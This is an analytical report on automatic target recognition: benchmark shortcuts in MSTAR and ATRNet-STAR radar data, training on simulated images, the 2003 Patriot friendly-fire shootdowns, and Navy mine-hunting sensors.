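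These models often predicted better performance than tests showed. In related work, Irving and Washburn compared predictions with results from 56 km² of real imagery around Stockbridge, New York. They found that their model of the background had left out the "hostile characteristics" of real clutter, such as tree lines, shadows and man-made objects. Fred Garber and Zelnio tested their own error estimates on 1,512 radar returns from three types of aircraft, and those estimates were also too optimistic.

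More data cannot remove the need for assumptions. Dudgeon cites a proof that, for any finite set of training data, some possible distribution of images is complicated enough to make an estimate of the best achievable error badly wrong. Without further assumptions, the only estimate of that error guaranteed not to be too high is zero, which is no use to an engineer. A prediction for a new condition therefore always depends partly on a theory of how that condition affects the image, and engineers have to check that theory against new measurements.

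Dudgeon recommended a standard series of increasingly difficult recognition problems on which researchers could test their predictions as well as their recognizers. He also called for better descriptions of backgrounds and confusers, which most models had treated as random noise. In 2016, Ross and colleagues wrote that researchers had since developed many performance models, but rarely one that fit a particular need. Each combination of sensor, recognizer and purpose may require its own model.

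## What high scores on the public MSTAR data measured

The MSTAR program has ended, but its public images have been the main benchmark for radar target recognition for more than 25 years. According to *ATRNet-STAR*, more than half of recent studies still use them. Neural networks now score about 99% on these images. Networks have improved a great deal since the 1990s, but the test most researchers run is also far easier than the ones MSTAR's evaluators designed.

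### The usual split

In the usual test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. The two-degree difference hardly changes a vehicle's appearance. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that both sets show the same individual vehicles, with the same fittings, in the same places and at nearly the same headings.

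The image counts in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, show that the test covers ten vehicle types but only 14 vehicles: three BMP-2s, three T-72s and one of each of the other eight types. For those eight, a network would get the same score whether it had learned to recognize the type, the individual vehicle or the patch of grass the vehicle stood on.

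Camus and colleagues made the usual test slightly harder. They took a network design that had scored 95% on the usual split and trained it on only one of the three T-72s and one of the three BMP-2s. It recognized the T-72 it had trained on 93% of the time and the other two 72% of the time. For the BMP-2s, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. Some pairs of training and test vehicles gave much worse results than others, and training on one particular T-72 gave 65% on both of the others. The experiment covers only two types, and because each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, it cannot separate the effect of a new vehicle from that of new ground.

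Published scores are also hard to compare. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 versions with extended conditions, and researchers crop the images to different sizes. Everyone has the test images and their labels, so a team can adjust a design until it scores well on them, even without meaning to. At 99% accuracy a network misclassifies about 32 images, and a new method that reaches 99.5% classifies about 16 more correctly.

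### The grass as a clue

Researchers have known since 2004 that recognizers can use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. Shaya credits the discovery to R. Schumacher, who showed with K. Rosenbach in 2004 and with J. Schiller in 2005 that several recognition methods got high MSTAR scores from the clutter that training and test images shared. They warned against extrapolating those scores to real conditions, but the warning had little effect on the benchmark's popularity. In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017), Belloni, Balleri and colleagues still cited good scores on images with the target hidden as a sign of bias. They offered an alternative data set, made by turning large scale models of tanks on a turntable in front of a radar.

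Later studies, which Shaya also summarizes, tested whether the clutter contains enough information to identify the vehicle, and whether a network trained on ordinary images actually uses it. On the first question, Zhou and others trained a network on clutter alone in 2018, and it scored over 40%, against 10% for guessing. On the second, Heiligers and Huizing made saliency maps in 2018 for a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. In 2021 Belloni and others blanked out parts of the test images for a trained network. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter, and to 27% without the vehicle. However, a network that has never seen blanked-out images may fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar.

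Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on each region's contribution. They divided every image into target (*T*), shadow (*S*) and clutter (*C*), and measured the network's score for the correct type, *v*, with some regions visible and noise in place of the rest. The clutter's *Shapley value* is its average effect on the score over every order in which the three regions could appear:

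*φ*(*C*) = ⅓[*v*(*C*) − *v*(none)] + ⅙[*v*(*CT*) − *v*(*T*)] + ⅙[*v*(*CS*) − *v*(*S*)] + ⅓[*v*(*CTS*) − *v*(*TS*)]

Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the highest share from clutter, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Li and colleagues traced part of the networks' reliance on clutter to brightness. The ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness varies by vehicle type, with the same pattern in the training and test images. All the vehicles stood on flat grass, but the height, density and wetness of the grass affect the radar echo. When the researchers rescaled the clutter so that the ratio varied randomly within the same narrow range for every type, the networks relied on the clutter less. The larger networks still used it, probably because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

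Networks that see only the background of MSTAR images do several times better than chance, so the background can help recognition. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, concluded that it cannot. They trained two networks on MSTAR images with only the central part visible, and accuracy fell as they enlarged that part to include more ground. More likely, the background both helps and hurts, because a network that can already sort many training images by their grass learns less about what the vehicles look like.

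### Taking the vehicle out

The obvious remedy was a larger and more varied data set. China's National University of Defense Technology built one, ATRNet-STAR, with the stated aim of replacing MSTAR. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Eight people collected the data over six months, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then spent about four months on the annotation. Shaya notes that the advertised total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The real number, 97,375, is still nearly seven times the number of vehicle images in MSTAR.

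In 2026, Shaya tested whether the new data had removed the shortcut. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, a modern design pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya covered either the vehicle with a black square or everything except the vehicle, in both training and testing, so that the network was used to the mask. Every square in a data set was the same size, so it could not reveal the size of the vehicle. As a further check, one network was given only the position of the square, without the radar image. The table shows the average accuracy over three training runs.

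| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | – | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

When a square covered all of an MSTAR image except a frame 16 pixels wide at the edge, the network still identified the hidden vehicle almost three-quarters of the time. A smaller square gave nearly the same result, so the clue is spread across the ground and not just beside the vehicle. A network shown only the vehicle also scored 98.5%. Networks can therefore recognize these vehicles without the ground around them, but a score of 99% does not show that they have done so.

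ATRNet-STAR has the same fault despite its five scenes, because adding scenes does not fix a random split. Like the split in the tank legend, its standard split is random, with 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. The radar recorded each vehicle in four polarizations, so for many test images the training set probably contains the same vehicle on the same spot in another polarization.

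The third column uses another official split, in which the network trains on sandstone and bare soil and is then tested in the city, factory and woodland. Removing the background raised accuracy by eight points in these new scenes, whereas in the training scenes the network had reached 75.6% from the background alone. The results in this column also make it unlikely that shadows left visible by the masks explain that 75.6%. At a depression angle of 15°, a bus three metres tall casts a shadow 11 metres long, which could extend beyond the square covering the bus and reveal it. But shadows should have helped somewhat in the new scenes too, and there the network did barely better on images without vehicles than it did from the position of the square alone.

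But the background explains only part of the drop. When only the vehicle was visible, accuracy still fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. Buildings and trees hide parts of vehicles and add their own echoes. The vehicle headings also differ between training and test images. The drone imaged vehicles every 30° over sandstone and bare soil but every 5° over the city, so most city images show a heading absent from training. This is probably not the main cause, because accuracy on the factory images, also taken every 30°, was only about two points higher.

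Shaya then repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a *foundation model* for radar, meaning a network that learns general features from a large collection of images before being adapted to a particular task. It was trained on about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts. SARATR-X used the background more than ConvNeXt, which had learned from photographs, though one might expect radar training to make a network focus more on the vehicle. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above ConvNeXt, although the two were practically level on whole images. In new scenes it scored only 16.8%. Shaya suggests that filling in missing patches teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but has not tested this. The comparison covers one foundation model with one training recipe, and Shaya enlarged the images to fit it.

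### Gaps between viewing angles

*ATRNet-STAR* gives scores for ten networks on official tests that each change one condition. The table shows the best score on each test, which slightly overstates the field's performance, since nobody could have known in advance which network to pick.

| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% |
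| Polarization | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test) | 43.1% |
| Scene | 33.6% |
| Vehicle's heading (a 60° range in training, the rest in the test) | 29.0% |

Shaya measured how much accuracy fell when the gap between training and test depression angles was wider than MSTAR's two degrees. The networks were trained on all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles from 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Each network got 230 images per vehicle type regardless of the number of angles, so those trained on more angles did not have more data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

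Training at more angles did not help. With a gap of 15°, networks trained at one, two or three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Networks recognized vehicles at 45° better when all the training images were taken at 30° (71.0%) than when the same number were split between 15° and 30° (63.9%). This may not hold for a developer who can collect plenty of images at every angle.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. At a 15-degree gap they ranged from 37% to 73%, so the size of the gap is a rough guide at best. Networks transferred well between 30° and 45°, scoring 71–72% in both directions, but none scored above 42% at 60°. Geometry may explain this. For a vehicle 2.2 metres tall, the roof shifts towards the radar by 0.9 metres between 30° and 45° but by 1.6 metres between 45° and 60°. Between 15° and 30° the roof shifts by only 0.7 metres, but the shadow shortens by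 more than four metres.

### When the library has a hole

At a given angle, a military library of reference images will usually cover most vehicles and lack a few. Shaya imitated this by training on images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types at two angles, *A* and *B*, and of the other ten at *A* only, then testing at *B*. Shaya repeated this with a different ten each time, until every type had been left out of the training images at *B* once.

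| Angle *A* → angle *B* | Accuracy when no type has images at *B* | Accuracy on the missing types when the other 30 have them | Images of missing types that got a library type's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling in the library for the other vehicles made the network worse at recognizing the missing ones. It had apparently learned to label any image that looked like angle *B* as one of the types it was trained on at that angle. In the last row, the network chose one of those 30 types in about 98% of its errors. It was right on those 30 types 69–86% of the time, so a user checking it against vehicles in the library would find nothing wrong.

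Shaya describes these errors as confident identifications of the wrong vehicle, but the figures don't measure the network's confidence. The network also had no way to answer "unknown". SAIP's classifier could reject a poor match, although at coarser resolutions it still accepted most of the Humvees. A rejection threshold might also catch some of the errors here. Shaya proposes a simpler safeguard that needs no change to the network. The radar's angle is always known, so the software can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image of each candidate type and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

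### Training on simulated images

Simulation could fill such gaps cheaply, and for an adversary's newest tank it may be the only option. But it is hard to get a network trained on simulated images to work on real ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory's SAMPLE data, released in 2019, pair real images of ten vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained eight networks on only the simulated images, and the networks scored 36–79% on the real ones. When the researchers randomly varied the noise and the brightness of the clutter during training, the same networks scored 88–95%. Their scores fell only slightly when the researchers pasted the real vehicles onto other MSTAR backgrounds.

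SAMPLE makes the task unusually easy, though. Its makers adjusted computer models of the actual vehicles in the MSTAR collection to match notes and photographs from the site. They also shifted the real images until each vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. The images also cover only 70 degrees of heading. In 2022 Camus and colleagues tested methods that had scored up to 91% on SAMPLE, and the best score dropped to 49% when they undid the alignment and added other examples of the T-72 and BMP-2 to the test.

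They then tried training without inside knowledge, using ordinary 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles downloaded from the internet. They computed radar images from these models with MOCEM, a simulator that their company, Scalian, develops for the French defence ministry. The models had many errors. The truck was 40 centimetres too long and lacked its front winch, and the bulldozer's blade was at the wrong height. The best of the earlier methods scored 27% on real MSTAR images, or 54% when the training images included random shifts in the vehicle's position.

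That method was *adversarial training*, which slightly alters each training image in the way that most reduces the network's score for the right answer, so that the network cannot depend on fine details the simulator may have got wrong. Camus and colleagues kept it and reached an average of 75% by adding a larger network and *domain randomization*. This randomly varies the vehicle's position and the simulated clutter, noise and resolution, in the hope that real images will look like one more variation. Results still differed widely between vehicles, with 96% for the 2S1 howitzer but 48% for the BRDM-2 scout car.

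*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) added images from a second simulator, Salsa. Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle, whereas MOCEM searches for the plates and corners that give the strongest echoes. The researchers expected the two programs' errors to differ and partly cancel out, and accuracy rose to almost 88%. In August 2026, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reported 86% accuracy with Salsa alone. Salsa produced the 21,600 training images in under ten minutes on one graphics card, while the MOCEM images of 2022 had taken two weeks on two ordinary computers.

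That speed let Camus and colleagues simulate every image on 30 different ground surfaces. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, so the same tank gives different echoes on rough and smooth ground. Ignoring this variation could lower a network's accuracy by more than four points, and training on all 30 surfaces gave 87% accuracy. The ground therefore affects the vehicle's pixels as well as those around it, and a mask cannot remove the effect on the vehicle's pixels. This may be one reason Shaya's vehicle-only images did so badly in new scenes.

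A gap of 11 or 12 points remains between these results and the 99% of networks trained on real images, but it overstates how much worse simulation is. Simulated training images contain neither the grass at the MSTAR sites nor the individual vehicles, so a network trained on them cannot use either as a clue. In the 2022 work, the network trained on simulated images correctly classified 77% of the T-72 images and 80% of the BMP-2 images, compared with 72% and 68% for the network trained on real images of a different T-72 or BMP-2. However, the group has been developing its methods against the same public test images since at least 2022, and some of the gain may come from that. A test on vehicles and terrain that the group has never worked with would show how much.

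### Cheap controls and imperfect data

Shaya recommends that every published score come with three kinds of control:

- the accuracy with only the background visible and with only the vehicle visible, along with the size of the mask;
- the accuracy from the mask's position alone, if the vehicles are not centred;
- for tests at a new angle, the gap to the nearest training angle, and whether the amount of training data stayed the same.

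The first of these needs two extra training runs for each test, which is little extra work for a research group that already trains dozens of networks, and Shaya has published the code. The controls will not find every shortcut. A network that has learned the dents and fittings of the one ZIL-131 truck in MSTAR would easily pass the vehicle-only test. Catching that requires a second truck, which costs much more than a training run. Shaya's study also has limits. It uses only the brightness of the echoes and not their phase, relies mainly on one network design, and reports angle results in steps of 15 degrees, so it does not show how accuracy falls over the first few degrees.

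Researchers still use MSTAR, although its many known faults are a reason to drop it. *ATRNet-STAR* calls it outdated, and a test on which everyone scores 99% can no longer rank methods. The same paper says researchers keep using MSTAR because it includes the phase of the echoes as well as their strength, covers the target types fairly evenly, and documents each image well. Newer public datasets mostly show ships or, like ATRNet-STAR, civilian vehicles, and nobody knows how well results on delivery vans carry over to tanks. The images needed to find out are usually classified.

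The strongest argument for public data is the history of the shortcut. Researchers in several countries found it, measured it and traced part of its cause because they all had the same images. In 2026, a single author was able to check a new benchmark for the same fault within two years of its release. A classified collection in which each vehicle stood on its own patch of grass would have the same fault, but far fewer people could notice it. MSTAR is therefore still useful for studying how recognizers go wrong, but a score of 99% on the standard split is very weak evidence that a recognizer is ready for use.

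## Patriot missile batteries that classified friendly aircraft as threats

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies each track by speed, height and path rather than by image. This still resembles target recognition, because software assigns a type to something a sensor has detected and people act on the result. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft they had misclassified as missiles, killing three airmen. British and American investigators examined both shootdowns, leaving a rare public record of classification errors in combat.

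Patriot can fire in two modes, as John Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower airspace, which is far more crowded and ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army began to rely on that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

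In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed Patriot's performance. Crews could also fire in self-defence at *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the board of inquiry's reconstruction, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer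 automatically, but received no answer. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired at the Tornado.

Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. A bomber descending to land also fit them. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

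The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. Neither source explains its figure, and they may be counting from different moments. The difference matters because the board also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew could perhaps have waited if they had a minute, but with only 10 seconds and apparently about to be hit, they could do little except trust the system's classification.

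A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF code, would have prevented the shot, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. A complete power failure would presumably have stopped Mode 1 replies too, but the board still counted the missing codes as a factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

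US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, alongside the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and flight routes that did not account for the batteries' positions. The British list is more useful to testers because transponders sometimes fail, and testers need to know how the software will classify a friendly aircraft whose transponder does not respond.

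Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, causing no casualties. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

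On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed:

1. A Patriot battery reported the aircraft to the battalion's command centre as an Iraqi missile.
2. The command centre also designated the track as a missile.
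3. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for its own position.
4. The command centre, now "increasingly confident", ordered the launch of two interceptors.

Hawley describes the last step differently. The officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley also writes that the missile track was false and came from radar interference. As the interceptor approached, it switched on its seeker, searched for the supposed ballistic missile, and detected White's aircraft instead.

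The software may have mistaken a jet for a missile, or it may have shown a missile where there was nothing. Central Command did not explain the error. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, supports the second explanation, noting that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The details may be impossible to recover because the battalion's data recorders were not working, according to *Blue On Blue* (2004), a report by Riggs, a television journalist who had been embedded with the unit.

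The agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery mistakes one aircraft in 100 for a missile and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only one time in 10,000. But if the batteries use the same software to look at the same object, or their radars interfere with each other, both could be wrong about nearly one aircraft in 100.

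Riggs's unnamed sources said the crew that fired saw a highly credible missile symbol, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own battery. They could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a missile. That crew had more time, and its officers held fire to examine the flight data despite an order to launch. If this account is right, the system had the data that would have revealed the error, but the crew that fired had no time to look at it.

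### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, in which a track that looked like a missile probably was one. A classifier that mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would do well in such an attack, but in Iraq it would have reported about 41 friendly flights as missiles, along with the nine real missiles.

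About 60 Patriot units were monitoring the airspace. If each had tracked every flight once, together they would have had nearly 2.5 million chances to make a mistake. UPI (2003) reported that White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. US batteries fired at only 11 objects in the whole war, however, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. This share is much higher than the rate per sortie because missiles were rare compared with friendly flights, which is the rare-target problem again. To show with 95% confidence that the rate per sortie was below one in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights in a row without a shootdown, which only a simulation could provide.

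Misclassifications were much more common than shootdowns, so testers did not have to wait for a shootdown to find errors. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. Before the invasion, his team watched soldiers in a command post follow an apparent missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

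### What the Army knew before the war

Hawley reviewed old reports and found that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automatic engagement software could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and the Army did not teach crews about it. *Machine Failing* cites the military analyst Paul Scharre as saying that operational testing had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but according to Hawley nobody tested whether they could.

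IFF had a similar history. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, too few aircraft were positively identified during exercises and tests in the region. One reason was that transponders received more queries than they could handle. Heavy air traffic therefore made IFF less reliable when Patriot had more friendly aircraft to classify, so a test of one transponder in an empty sky would miss the problem.

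Only one flight simulator was available for Patriot's initial operational test, so testers could exercise only one battery at a time. They could not have seen neighbouring radars interfere with each other or one battery's mistake reinforce another's. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defence systems tried to tell friend from foe. In 1995 he reported that weapons used different message formats and different methods for deciding whether two tracks were the same object.

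The last warning came shortly before the invasion, when a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them, and doing so could have reduced the problem. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

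There are two compatible explanations for why known faults survived. According to *Machine Failing*, users first tried the system when it was nearly finished, and by then changing the basic design cost too much. Hawley adds that Army testers could require a program manager to produce a plan for fixing faulty equipment, but had no authority to demand one from the commands responsible for training. Officials often dismissed operators' performance problems as training issues to fix later, and most of those fixes never happened.

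### Crews who trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for a study of why Patriot operators had shown what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, who led the study, traced the trust to the 1991 war, which the Army regarded as a triumph for Patriot. Afterwards the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The crews' culture, in a phrase Hawley quotes, emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

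Crews trained mainly through drills with a known correct response. An Army board of inquiry criticized these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, but that the training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. Completing the training therefore did not show that a crew could catch the software's mistakes.

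The job was also hard to do well. Vane described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An analyst using SAIP could leave a difficult image on the screen while others waited, but a Patriot operator had to stay alert through long uneventful periods, then judge a track almost at once. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

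In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, so he is not a neutral judge, but the Army's board, the British board and the Defense Science Board all criticized the same habits. Hawley also criticizes his own profession. He acknowledges that 20 years of official human-factors assessments of Patriot failed to discuss the loss of effective human control.

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. That is plausible for the battery that shot down White, but the crew to the south caught the error when it had more time. According to Riggs, the day after White's death, operators at the battery that had fired saw 15 missile symbols at once and lost contact with their command centre, but still held fire. The battery's officers no longer trusted the screen. Better training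 can help crews that have time to check a classification, but only better classification or stricter firing rules can help those that don't.

### Whether the intercepts justified the risk

Patriot's defenders could point to its success against real missiles. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable. The missiles caused no coalition casualties or damage, and the board called the result "a substantial success". Commanders had feared chemical warheads, so holding fire also carried a serious risk.

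Critics replied that the targets were fairly easy. In *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information points out that none of the missiles Patriot faced were Scuds, which had been hard to hit in 1991, and that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but argued that their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude made them somewhat demanding targets.

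The nine intercepts are a weaker justification for the Tornado shootdown than for the F/A-18 shootdown. All nine were of ballistic missiles, but the crew fired at the Tornado under the rule for anti-radiation missiles, so tightening that rule would not have prevented any of the intercepts. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge because the automatic mode that launched the interceptors at White's aircraft also let crews respond to ballistic missiles in time.

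### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, but Iraq launched no more for Patriot to intercept. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. Britain began modifying Tornado cockpits to warn of every kind of IFF failure, and introducing an IFF check after take-off.

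The Army wrote new software and tried adding a larger command post, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to decide whether to fire. By 2007 it had tested both. Hawley, whose team took part in the tests, reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews were poorly trained, so nobody could tell how much of this the software caused. Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to approve the software on the promise of later fixes, and the formal request to release it mostly left out the problems with training and operators' performance.

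Air defences still endanger friendly aircraft. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, apparently shot down by Kuwaiti air defences (Abraham 2026, *Iran war*). Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong and now taught crews to question its classifications. But the Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

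## Navy recognizers for sea mines

Sailors hunting sea mines have much more time than Patriot crews, who had seconds to judge a track. But they may have hundreds of suspicious objects to check, and one missed mine can sink a ship.

Mine hunting has four steps. The crew *detects* an object, *classifies* it as mine-like or not, *identifies* it (usually with a camera) as a mine or something harmless, and *neutralizes* it if it is a mine. Recognition software helps mainly with the first two steps. Most searches use sonar, which forms images from sound echoes. Mines may lie on the seabed or under it, float underwater on a mooring cable, or sit just below the surface. No single sensor covers all these positions well.

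The Navy SBIR request for research proposals *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* states that developers built current recognizers for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In coastal waters with mixed bottoms and plenty of marine life, the software has trouble telling targets from clutter. Mines are also rare, so most contacts are false. DOT&E's *MH-60S*, in the annual report for fiscal 2014, points out that each false contact left on the list takes time to identify and may use up one of the ship's limited neutralizers.

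### Two sensors and their requirements

From 2011, DOT&E followed the testing of two sensors that the Navy was developing for its littoral combat ships, small warships for coastal waters. The AN/AQS-20A is a towed body with several sonars, some for the seabed and others for moored mines. The Navy wanted to tow it from the MH-60S helicopter, but DOT&E reported in fiscal 2012 that the helicopter lacked the power to tow it safely. The remaining option was to tow it from an unmanned, mostly submerged diesel craft. The craft and the sonar together made up the Remote Minehunting System (RMS). The craft recorded the sonar data, and after it returned, sailors reviewed the recordings at a workstation and marked mine-like objects.

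The second sensor, the Airborne Laser Mine Detection System (ALMDS), looks for mines near the surface by shining a laser into the water from the helicopter.

The Navy's requirements included:

- *Probability of detection and classification*, the share of mines that the system finds and marks as mine-like. ALMDS had to reach a minimum in every band of depth, and an average over all of them.
- *False classification density*, a false alarm rate that counts harmless objects marked as mine-like.
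- *Depth accuracy*, for the sonar, since a crew that has the wrong depth may not find the mine again.
- *Search rate*, the area covered in a given time.

DOT&E's public chapters report whether a sensor met these requirements but leave out the numerical limits, so a reader cannot tell how far a sensor fell short.

DOT&E's *RMS*, in the fiscal 2014 report, objects that the sonar's search rate requirement set no limit on false alarms and left out the time operators spend assessing contacts and weeding out false ones. A system could therefore meet all its main requirements and still clear mines too slowly for the ship's mission.

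### Results by depth and water

The table combines the fiscal 2014 findings with those in DOT&E's *RMS* and DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2015.

| Position of the mine | Sensor | Detection and classification |
|---|---|---|
| Near the surface | Laser | Met the requirement in favourable conditions, but not in all depth bands or all conditions |
| Moored near the surface, at depths the laser reaches only in very clear water | Sonar | Not shown to meet the requirement in a single pass |
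| Shallow water generally | Sonar | Had trouble meeting the requirement |
| Moored in deep water, close to the bottom | Sonar | Not shown to meet the requirement in a single pass |
| On the seabed, with a stealthy design | Sonar | Not shown to meet the requirement in a single pass |

In murky water, the laser cannot see mines moored a little below the surface, and the Navy had not shown that the sonar could find them reliably. DOT&E did not publish the sonar's scores by type of seabed, which a commander would want to know when moving from one sea to another.

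False contacts were a problem from the start. In 2012 the sonar exceeded the Navy's limit on false contacts in two of its three search modes, and by 2014 DOT&E reported that it did so in every mode. The tests may have differed, so the sonar did not necessarily get worse, but the problem had clearly not been fixed. In the laser's first operational assessment, also in 2012, DOT&E found that the laser searched too slowly, missed too many mines, did not reach the required depth and raised too many false contacts.

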